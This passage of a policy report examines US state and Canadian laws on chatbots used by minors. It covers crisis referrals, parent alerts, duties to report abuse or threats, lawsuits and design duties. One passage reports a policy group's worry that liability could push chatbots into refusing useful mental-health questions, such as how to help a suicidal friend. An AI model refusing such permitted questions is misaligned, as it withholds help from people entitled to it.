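None of the six statutes from California, New York, Washington and Oregon requires a company to look for signs of child abuse or to act on any it finds. Official summaries of the other two laws mention no such duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) states that nothing in Colorado's law requires a company to disclose confidential information.

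Adam's Law mentions child abuse mainly to say that a chatbot may give a child suitable information about it. Companies must assess whether their chatbots could harm children, but the assessment covers only harm "caused by the child's use" of a chatbot. If a child tells a chatbot about a stepfather's beatings, the assessment doesn't cover the beatings, because using the chatbot didn't cause them.

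Some rules on how a chatbot talks could still help the boy indirectly. California requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to a professional or another appropriate adult. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbots from encouraging minors to keep their conversations secret or avoid seeking help. If the boy asks whether he should tell his teacher, a chatbot that follows these rules will not talk him out of it.

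Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists "encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults" among the manipulative techniques that companies must try to prevent. A chatbot might have good reason to advise the 14-year-old to say nothing to his stepfather until he has spoken to a teacher. That advice probably wouldn't break the law, which targets techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. But a cautious company might train its chatbot never to advise a child to keep anything from a parent.

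#### Violence dropped from the bills

The laws address the 16-year-old's threat even less. Adam's Law requires a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others, but the company doesn't have to look for threats that the child thought of alone.

New York legislators considered a bill, described in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025), that would have required a protocol for users who expressed possible physical harm to others. Article 47, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers only suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

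Connecticut may be an exception. An early version of its bill would have required companies to detect and address any expression indicating a risk of suicide, self-harm or "imminent violence" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The General Assembly's analysis of a later version refers to specified expressions "such as self-harm", so it is unclear whether violence is one of them. Even the early version would have required companies only to have a protocol, not to call the police.

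Another California bill, AB 1988, came closer to a duty to warn. As the California State Assembly described it, the company would have to monitor for "credible crisis expressions", including expressions of intent to harm others. When it detected one, it would have to pause the conversation and have a human moderator decide what to do next. The moderator could notify "appropriate contacts or authorities" but would not have to. The bill was in the state Senate in May 2026.

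#### A rule that could hide danger

New York's newer law could make some disclosures harder to notice. From January 2027, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal life more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. Legislators evidently wanted to stop chatbots from building false intimacy with children. But if the 15-year-old writes on Monday that she wants to die and asks on Tuesday how to give away her dog, the second message is alarming only in light of the first.

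The New York law has no exception for safety. A company could argue that a separate classifier is not part of the chatbot and may therefore look at older messages, but the law doesn't settle this. In California, Adam's Law requires a chatbot's long-term memory to be off by default for children, but it doesn't count information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" as memory.

### What companies must report and who can sue

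| Law | What the company must report | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The number of crisis referrals and its protocols, to the state every year from July 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law | A summary of an independent audit, to the attorney general, usually every two years and first due by 2029 | Public prosecutors, a child harmed by certain violations, or a parent acting for that child |
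| New York Article 47 | Nothing | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051-B | Nothing | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | The number of crisis referrals and its protocol, on its website and in its app | The attorney general and private individuals |
| Oregon SB 1546 | The number of crisis referrals and its protocol, on a public website every year | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
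| Colorado HB26-1263 | Information about its protocol, to the attorney general every year | The attorney general, under consumer protection law |

The published figures will be the first legally required figures on how companies respond to suicidal users, but they will show little about minors. No law in the table requires a company to count minors separately from adults, or to count its alerts to parents and referrals to police. SB 243 even limits the report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention to "only the information listed", so a company could not add a figure for minors to it.

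A count of referrals, like OpenAI's claim about hotline displays, leaves out the users who needed a referral and didn't get one. Each Oregon report covers the previous calendar year, so the figures for 2027, the law's first year, may not appear until December 2028.

The audits under Adam's Law could be more informative, because an independent auditor will examine whether a company followed its own crisis protocol. But the attorney general will ordinarily receive only a summary, and the public will see a less detailed one. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could exclude many small companion apps. In the tests by Brewster and colleagues, companion chatbots gave far fewer referrals than general-purpose assistants.

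#### Suits by families

These laws could make it easier for a family to sue. Parents suing under SB 243 can rely on a duty the legislature has already created, such as the duty to have a protocol that provides crisis referrals, instead of having to persuade a court that the company owed their child a duty of care. They would still have to show that the violation caused the injury, and a company could argue that a child who ignored one hotline number would have ignored another.

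The right to sue under Adam's Law is narrower. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a child can sue over actual harm resulting from a failure to follow the crisis protocol. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The right to sue does not cover a failure to notify a parent after a child has seriously self-harmed. If a company knew about a girl's injury but told nobody, and she later died, her parents could not sue under Adam's Law over the missing notice. A public prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one.

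### Which chatbots count as companions?

Because many teenagers confide in general-purpose assistants, each state has to decide whether a law on companions should reach ChatGPT and Gemini.

California's SB 243 covers systems that give humanlike responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong think this is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots, since the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on whether the company intended it as a companion. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a chatbot that a girl uses both for help with essays and to talk about her loneliness is not used only for productivity.

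New York's Article 47 and Oregon's law depend more on design. They cover a chatbot only if it is designed to simulate a relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that its assistant never asks emotional questions unless the user raises the subject. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which sounds much like how companies describe their general-purpose assistants.

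New York's newer law avoids most of these arguments by covering any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they cannot answer on other subjects. But this law does not require crisis referrals, and Article 47 keeps its narrower definition. From January, a general-purpose chatbot outside Article 47 must therefore avoid flattering New York teenagers, but neither law requires it to refer them to a crisis line.

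The laws also differ on educational chatbots. Washington exempts only narrow teaching tools that offer no open-ended companionship, while Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, even if it can converse freely. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for educational use, but has no similar exemption for schools. A case like *Emma v. Google*, in which a 13-year-old used Gemini on a school Chromebook, might therefore have a different outcome in each state.

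MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* concludes that the definitions of a companion chatbot in both the Oregon and Washington laws are unclear. A clearer definition may not be possible, because people can use the same product as a calculator and as a confidant.

#### Lobbying over the laws

The Business Council of New York State called New York's definition overly broad and wrote that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law firm DLA Piper made a similar point about Connecticut, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. A company may find it safer to refuse minors altogether because it is difficult to build a language model that reliably avoids every behaviour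 on the state's list.

New York's law bans chatbot features, not chatbots themselves, so the council overstated what the law does on paper, though the council's prediction about its effect is more plausible. The twelve banned features include flattery and anything framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, and a company could face a $25,000 penalty for a violation. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If companies respond by excluding teenagers, the parents of those who get in by posing as adults won't receive alerts.

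A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law unless legislators reduced its "overly prescriptive and burdensome" obligations, according to the California State Assembly. TechNet, a trade group, objected that it overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups. The final law repealed SB 243's rules for minors and delayed audits for smaller companies. Legislators also removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and a right for families to seek punitive damages. Buffy Wicks, who co-wrote the law, said they had negotiated with stakeholders for months, but that doesn't prove which objections, if any, caused the changes.

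The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says that Big Tech "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another this year. Bills fail for many reasons, so the claim needs evidence from each state. In New York, the companies failed to stop the bill, which passed unanimously.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has not passed a similar law. One pending bill, the CHATBOT Act, would require parent alerts nationwide, a mandate that the digital rights group EFF opposes. Senators introduced another, the GUARD Act, in October 2025, and that version would have banned companion chatbots for minors. If the current Congress does not pass a bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

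The case for a compulsory alert is that, unlike a hotline referral, it can bring in a parent who can stay with a suicidal child all night. At present, whether the 15-year-old's mother gets an alert depends on whether the maker of her daughter's chatbot has chosen to offer them. A federal rule could also cover the many states that have no chatbot law.

The case against a mandate is strongest for children like the 14-year-old. Without an exception for dangerous parents, a mandate would turn a company's mistake into a legal obligation. With one, reviewers would have to judge from a few messages whether a parent is dangerous. A mandate could also increase the fear of being reported that keeps some teenagers quiet, and it would not make the classifier more accurate.

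#### Could Washington override the states?

A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could replace their rules. In California, a federal minimum could require alerts and leave the other protections in Adam's Law in place, while a law that replaced state rules could also remove families' right to sue.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress to create a national framework that would override many of those laws.

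The order exempted child safety laws from that proposal, but the exemption doesn't bind the task force, which could still challenge a chatbot law in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Adam's Law and the others remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Even then, state officials could sue under general consumer protection laws. According to ABC News, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

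### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting moved the Canadian debate towards police referrals, which American legislators have mostly not addressed. Soon afterwards David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a national rule on when AI companies must contact the police. Canada's previous online safety bill, the Online Harms Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would not have created such a rule. It dealt mainly with social media and excluded private messages.

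Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, already allowed OpenAI to warn someone. It lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Unlike the American emergency exception, it allows disclosure to a parent or a school as well as the police. The company must then inform the user in writing without delay, which could alert a dangerous person to the investigation.

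A new Canadian duty would have to turn that permission into an obligation, and its effect would depend on the threshold for reporting. If the law required a report only when violence was imminent, OpenAI could argue that it would have had nothing to report when it reviewed the attacker's account about eight months before the shooting. A duty to report every credible threat might have covered the attacker, but companies would also have to give the police the names of many teenagers who would never have hurt anyone.

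## Should chatbot companies have a legal duty to report or warn?

People who argue about a duty to report or warn usually have one kind of danger in mind. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadians have mostly discussed threats to others, while American legislators have focused on suicide. Few proposals deal with a child who discloses abuse at home. None of the five main options would work well for all three teenagers.

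### Treat companies as mandated reporters

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes most restrictions on minors' use of chatbots but supports a reporting duty for some products. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Congress should require companies to report abuse when their companion chatbots play roles such as teacher, therapist or nurse. More generally, ITIF thinks a chatbot doing a licensed professional's work should meet standards comparable to that profession's, but not higher ones.

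This option would help the 14-year-old the most. A company would need only reasonable suspicion to report what he said about his stepfather. Child protective services could then visit his home and check whether what he said is true, which neither a chatbot nor a reviewer can do.

The difficulty is deciding which chatbots the duty covers, and ITIF itself warns that a poorly drafted law could cover more technology than legislators intended. The decision is easy for a chatbot character called "Therapist" but harder for ChatGPT, which a pupil may use for algebra every evening although OpenAI doesn't present it as a teacher. A law that left out general-purpose assistants would miss many of the children who confide in chatbots, but including those assistants could send child protective services many reports about children it had no way to find.

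### Require action after a trained reviewer finds serious danger

Lior supports a narrower duty that begins only after people have reviewed a flagged chat, and would apply it first to the most serious and credible threats. The company would already know about the danger by then, so it could comply without reading more children's chats.

British Columbia wants a similar duty across Canada. In a statement from the B.C. government (2026), Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, called for "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert on cybersecurity law, told The Logic that the federal government would have to define the threshold "very narrowly". She also thinks a carefully drafted duty could cover serious threats that are not imminent, according to the Saskatchewan radio station 620 CKRM.

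*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) proposes that companies send serious threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, and that independent experts outside the company review them and decide whether to tell the police. Van Dort cites a European precedent, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about serious threats to life or safety. That duty concerns suspected crimes, so it would not naturally cover the 15-year-old's plan.

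Experts may well judge threats better than a company's reviewers, but they would have far more to read. In the earlier invented example, software flagged 11,335 of a million teenagers in a week, and the company's reviewers forwarded only 1,714 of them. If every flag went straight to a tipline, ten million teenagers would generate about 5.9 million reports a year at the same rate, more than the number of referrals American child protective services receive.

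### Hand the conversation to a crisis counsellor

In a live handover, a counsellor joins the chat or takes over by phone, so the child doesn't have to dial a number and start again. CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that companies must connect suicidal users directly with professional help, and that a generic page of resources is not enough. CHILD USA, a child protection think tank, lists rapid escalation to a human among the duties legislators could impose. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* cites an American Psychological Association advisory, which concluded more generally that crises require human intervention.

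The main advantage of a counsellor over a reviewer is that the counsellor can question the 15-year-old and help her decide whom to wake. The girl also keeps some control, because nobody in her family has to know unless the danger is imminent and she refuses every safer step.

California's AB 1988 is the closest bill to a required handover. Its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) sets out three steps:

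1. When a user first credibly expresses an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot shows ways to reach 988 and warns that it will pause if this happens again.
2. If the user does so again within 72 hours, the chatbot stops conversing.
3. The pause lasts until a human moderator has read the exchange, decided what to do and recorded the reasons.

The moderator works for the company and doesn't have to speak to the user, so this is not a true handover. The bill also sets no deadline for the review. The girl would get a phone number the first time she wrote "tonight", but if she wrote it again, the chatbot would stop answering her until the moderator arrived. An earlier draft would have limited the pause to 20 minutes.

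The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting AB 1988. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), a broadband trade association opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. The bill passed the Assembly, but in June 2026 its author, Gail Pellerin, cancelled its final scheduled hearing in a Senate committee, which probably ended its chances for the session.

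A required handover would also need many more counsellors. The 988 line has averaged roughly 120,000 contacts a week since its launch. At the rates in the invented example, software would flag about 113,000 of ten million teenagers each week. If they all accepted the handover, 988's weekly contacts could nearly double. Handing over only the cases that reviewers had confirmed would increase contacts by about 14%, but each teenager would have to wait for the review.

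### Let the minor choose a trusted adult

A company could ask each teenager to name an adult it can contact in an emergency, such as an aunt, a teacher or a friend's mother. No prominent group appears to be campaigning to make this a legal duty. The idea comes mainly from OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which is for adults, and from Lior's suggestion that users could name an emergency contact in advance.

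It deals well with the problem of dangerous parents, because a child usually knows better than a reviewer which adults are safe. Teenagers might also disclose more if they had chosen who would hear about it. If the 14-year-old named his teacher, and the teacher learned of the beatings from the alert, the teacher would probably have to report them. The abuse would then be officially reported without the company becoming a mandated reporter.

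Some teenagers would not name a contact, perhaps including those who confide in chatbots because they trust no adult. A controlling parent could insist on being the contact. A teenager might choose an adult who was exploiting them, and that person would then be the first to learn that the child had confided in the chatbot. A company could ask a second adult to confirm the choice, but for the 14-year-old the obvious second adult is his stepfather.

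### Impose no duty to tell anyone

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the legal scholar Robert Diab gives the fullest argument against a duty to report threats. Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. Diab points out that a chatbot company would instead have to use fragments of text to predict what somebody will do, on services where people also write crime novels, play violent games and vent their anger.

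Diab expects that a legal duty would lead companies to report ambiguous messages to protect themselves, which would burden the police and discourage people from thinking through difficult feelings with a chatbot. Diab also doubts that a lack of information was the main failure in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the police already knew the attacker well. Diab would prefer that governments negotiate voluntary standards. In March 2026, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would set up a direct line to the RCMP and re-examine past cases.

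Others object to particular mandates. EFF argues that the federal CHATBOT Act would force companies to build the same invasive monitoring for users of very different ages. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist (2026) opposed using Canada's previous online safety bill to regulate chatbots.

Diab's argument about prediction is strong for the 16-year-old but much weaker for the 14-year-old, who is describing something that has already happened. Diab's own examples of people with a duty to report include doctors who suspect abuse. Voluntary standards also depend on companies following them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

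### How each option would handle the three disclosures

The table shows who would hear about each disclosure, how soon, and what could go wrong. The times are rough estimates that apply only if the software detects the message.

| Option | 14-year-old beaten by his stepfather | 15-year-old who plans to die tonight | 16-year-old threatening a named classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated reporting | Child protective services, within a day or two. It may not be able to find him. | Nobody, because her plan is not abuse. | Nobody, because his threat is not child abuse by a caregiver. |
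| Duty after human review | Child protective services, within hours, if the law covers abuse. Reviewers may think the beatings are not serious enough. | A parent or an ambulance service, within an hour or so. The review may finish too late. | The police, within hours. They may visit a boy who was only venting. |
| Live handover | A counsellor, within minutes. He may not give his name. | A counsellor, within minutes. She may close the chat. | A counsellor, within minutes. He may refuse to talk, and nobody warns the classmate. |
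| Chosen adult | The adult he named, within an hour or so. He may have had to name his stepfather. | The adult she named, within an hour or so. That person may be asleep or far away. | The adult he named, within an hour or so. That person may not believe he is serious. |
| No duty | Nobody, unless he tells someone himself. | A linked parent, if the company offers alerts and they work. | The police, if the company decides to call them. |

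The 15-year-old needs someone quickly, which favours a live handover. The classmate needs someone to act even if the 16-year-old objects, and only a duty to tell the police or the classmate's family would ensure that. A report to child protective services would probably help the 14-year-old most, but if he didn't expect it, he might never confide in a chatbot again.

A legislature could combine these options. For example, it could require an immediate handover for the 15-year-old, then require the company to alert a safe adult or an emergency service if she closed the chat and a reviewer still thought she was in danger.

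### Designing a duty

#### The threshold

Abuse and threats need different reporting thresholds. If the law required a report to the police on reasonable suspicion, officers might visit every boy who wrote that he wanted to kill his brother. If it required a report only when danger was imminent, the 14-year-old could describe years of beatings without triggering one. A law could use reasonable suspicion for abuse and a higher standard, such as a credible threat of serious violence, for police referrals. It should not require the violence to be imminent, because the police would have time to prevent an attack planned for three months later.

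Suicide is a harder case because many children don't state a plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death, but not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A vague remark like this is a good reason for a chatbot to ask a follow-up question, but not to call an ambulance.

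#### The recipient when a parent may be the abuser

The CHATBOT Act would give parents a large role. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), companies would have to get a parent's verified consent before a minor could create an account, and give parents tools to "easily monitor, analyze, and understand" how their child uses a chatbot. EFF adds that companies would have to alert parents if a teenager tried to bypass the controls. These tools could help the 15-year-old's mother notice that something was wrong, but they could also show the 14-year-old's stepfather that the boy had been talking about him.

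A safer rule would require the reviewer to check the chat for signs of danger at home before telling a parent. If there were any, the company would have to contact child protective services, or the police in an emergency. If not, the chatbot could still ask the teenager which adult would be safe to tell. The law would also have to allow the company to contact that adult, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only government bodies.

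#### Immunity for reporting and for staying silent

Teachers and online services already have broad immunity for reports made in good faith, and a new duty for chatbot companies would need to include the same protection. It would also need to give some protection to companies that reviewed a conversation carefully and decided not to report it. If companies can be penalized only for failing to report, they have an incentive to report almost everything.

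Suppose a company must pay a fine, *F*, whenever it fails to report a real danger, and each report costs it *c*. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, reporting is cheaper than silence whenever:

*p* × *F* > *c*

The maximum fine for a large service's first failure to report to the CyberTipline is currently $850,000. With that fine and a hypothetical cost of $50 per report, the company would save money by reporting any case with more than a 1 in 17,000 chance of being real.

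A law could therefore protect a company if a trained reviewer read the surrounding conversation in time, applied a published standard and recorded the reasons for not reporting. The company should lose this protection if its managers overruled the reviewer without a good reason, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege OpenAI's leaders did.

#### Telling the child beforehand

A notice that a teenager accepted when opening an account, perhaps two years earlier, is a poor substitute for a therapist's explanation of confidentiality. A chatbot could repeat the notice in a sentence or two when a conversation first turns to suicide, abuse or violence. This would deter some disclosures, but a child who learned about the rule only after an alert would have good reason to feel betrayed.

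The 16-year-old should also know the general rule in advance. But the company should not have to tell him that it is reporting him to the police, because he might attack sooner or destroy evidence.

#### Public statistics

Canada's federal government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require chatbot companies to take emergency measures in crises and publish digital safety plans, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would not require them to report anyone. The plan a company submits to a new regulator would have to include any criteria it has for telling the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously injure someone else, but a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

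British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but complained that it doesn't require companies to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes the opposite complaint, predicting that companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to pass sensitive chats to the police.

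In September, Sharma also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

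Published criteria would let parents see what a company has promised, but parents would also need figures to judge whether it keeps that promise. The most useful figures would cover minors separately and show how many chats the software flagged, how many a person read and how quickly, whom the company told, and how many cases it dismissed. A count of crisis referrals would not be enough, because it could fall if a classifier became worse at noticing vague remarks about death.

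#### Whether the agencies could cope

OpenAI makes about 200 police referrals a quarter, which are unlikely to strain any police force, but a duty with penalties could produce many more. Laidlaw told paNOW, a Canadian news site, that the police could not handle a report of every suspicion. Child protective services already screen out over half of the referrals they receive. Canada considered a reporting duty in 2021 and dropped it after opposition.

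A specialist agency could filter the reports before they reach the police. Diab compares this to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives reports from banks and decides which to pass to the police. He thinks such an agency would reduce over-reporting but would have only the same fragments of text as the company. That is true when a report arrives, but an agency with legal powers could find out more than a company can. It could ask a school whether the 16-year-old and the classmate know each other, or ask the police whether there is a gun at his address.

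### Would a duty reward companies for not looking?

If a duty begins only when a reviewer has read a chat, a company can avoid it by hiring fewer reviewers. A company that read nothing would then face less legal risk than one that reviewed chats carefully and sometimes made mistakes.

Companies don't always respond this way. OpenAI, for example, searches for child abuse images even though the CyberTipline law doesn't require it to. But ambiguous chats need human reviewers, so a company would save more money by not reviewing them than by not searching for images that software can match.

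Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence. The usual American test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning whether it does. Both conditions could be met if a classifier was 95% confident that the 15-year-old was suicidal and company policy forbade anyone to open her chat.

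Courts may be able to punish a company that ignores its classifier's warnings, but not one that never built a classifier. A company without a classifier would know that some of its users were suicidal but would have no belief about any particular child, and it could defend its decision not to search as respect for privacy.

A statute could address both problems. It could treat a company as knowing about a message if its classifier gave the message a high risk score and nobody reviewed it within a set time, such as an hour for suicide. Companies might respond by making their classifiers less sensitive, so independent auditors would have to test them with realistic messages. The law could also grant immunity only to companies that passed the audit, which would encourage them to monitor chats without requiring it. A requirement to search chats for evidence of crime would face the Fourth Amendment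 problem.

State laws on suicide already make it harder for companies to ignore suicide risk, because a chatbot cannot give a crisis referral unless its software detects that risk. No state chatbot law appears to require software that detects abuse, so a duty that depends on what a company knows would give companies the clearest incentive to ignore children like the 14-year-old.

### A duty of care in design

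Some advocates would rather regulate how companies build chatbots than require them to report or warn. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues that lawsuits mostly provide a remedy after a child has been harmed, so Congress should require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. Nonnecke works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also wants companies to test their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. In *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, three former federal officials, list six measures that legislators and regulators might consider, which include a duty of care but not a duty to report.

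The two duties apply at different times. Under a duty of care, a court could ask why a chatbot encouraged the 15-year-old to keep talking until three in the morning, or promised her secrecy. A duty to report would begin only after she typed her plan. A company could breach either duty while complying with the other. For example, it could send alerts promptly when children disclose such plans, yet run a chatbot that makes them more isolated.

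A duty of care would also avoid some of the privacy problem, because a company can test a chatbot on invented conversations without reading any real child's. But this duty overlaps with a duty to report or warn once a company offers alerts. A company that advertised alerts for parents and never checked that they arrived might have failed to take reasonable care, even if no law required it to tell anyone.

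ITIF opposes a general duty of care because it considers "harm" too vague. It expects expensive lawsuits, and fears that companies would try to avoid them by blocking useful information about mental health, suicide and sexuality. A teenager who asked how to help a suicidal friend might then get a refusal. Nonnecke replies that the car and toy industries grew despite safety rules, and that a reasonableness standard would expect less of a startup than of a large company. Those are good answers to the worry about cost, but they are less convincing about vagueness. Engineers can measure what a crash does to a dummy, but experts may disagree about whether a sad conversation harmed a child.

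A duty of care might also fail to protect the 14-year-old, because his stepfather, not the chatbot, is causing the harm. To cover him, a legislature would have to specify that companies should expect abused children to confide in their chatbots and must have a safe way to respond.
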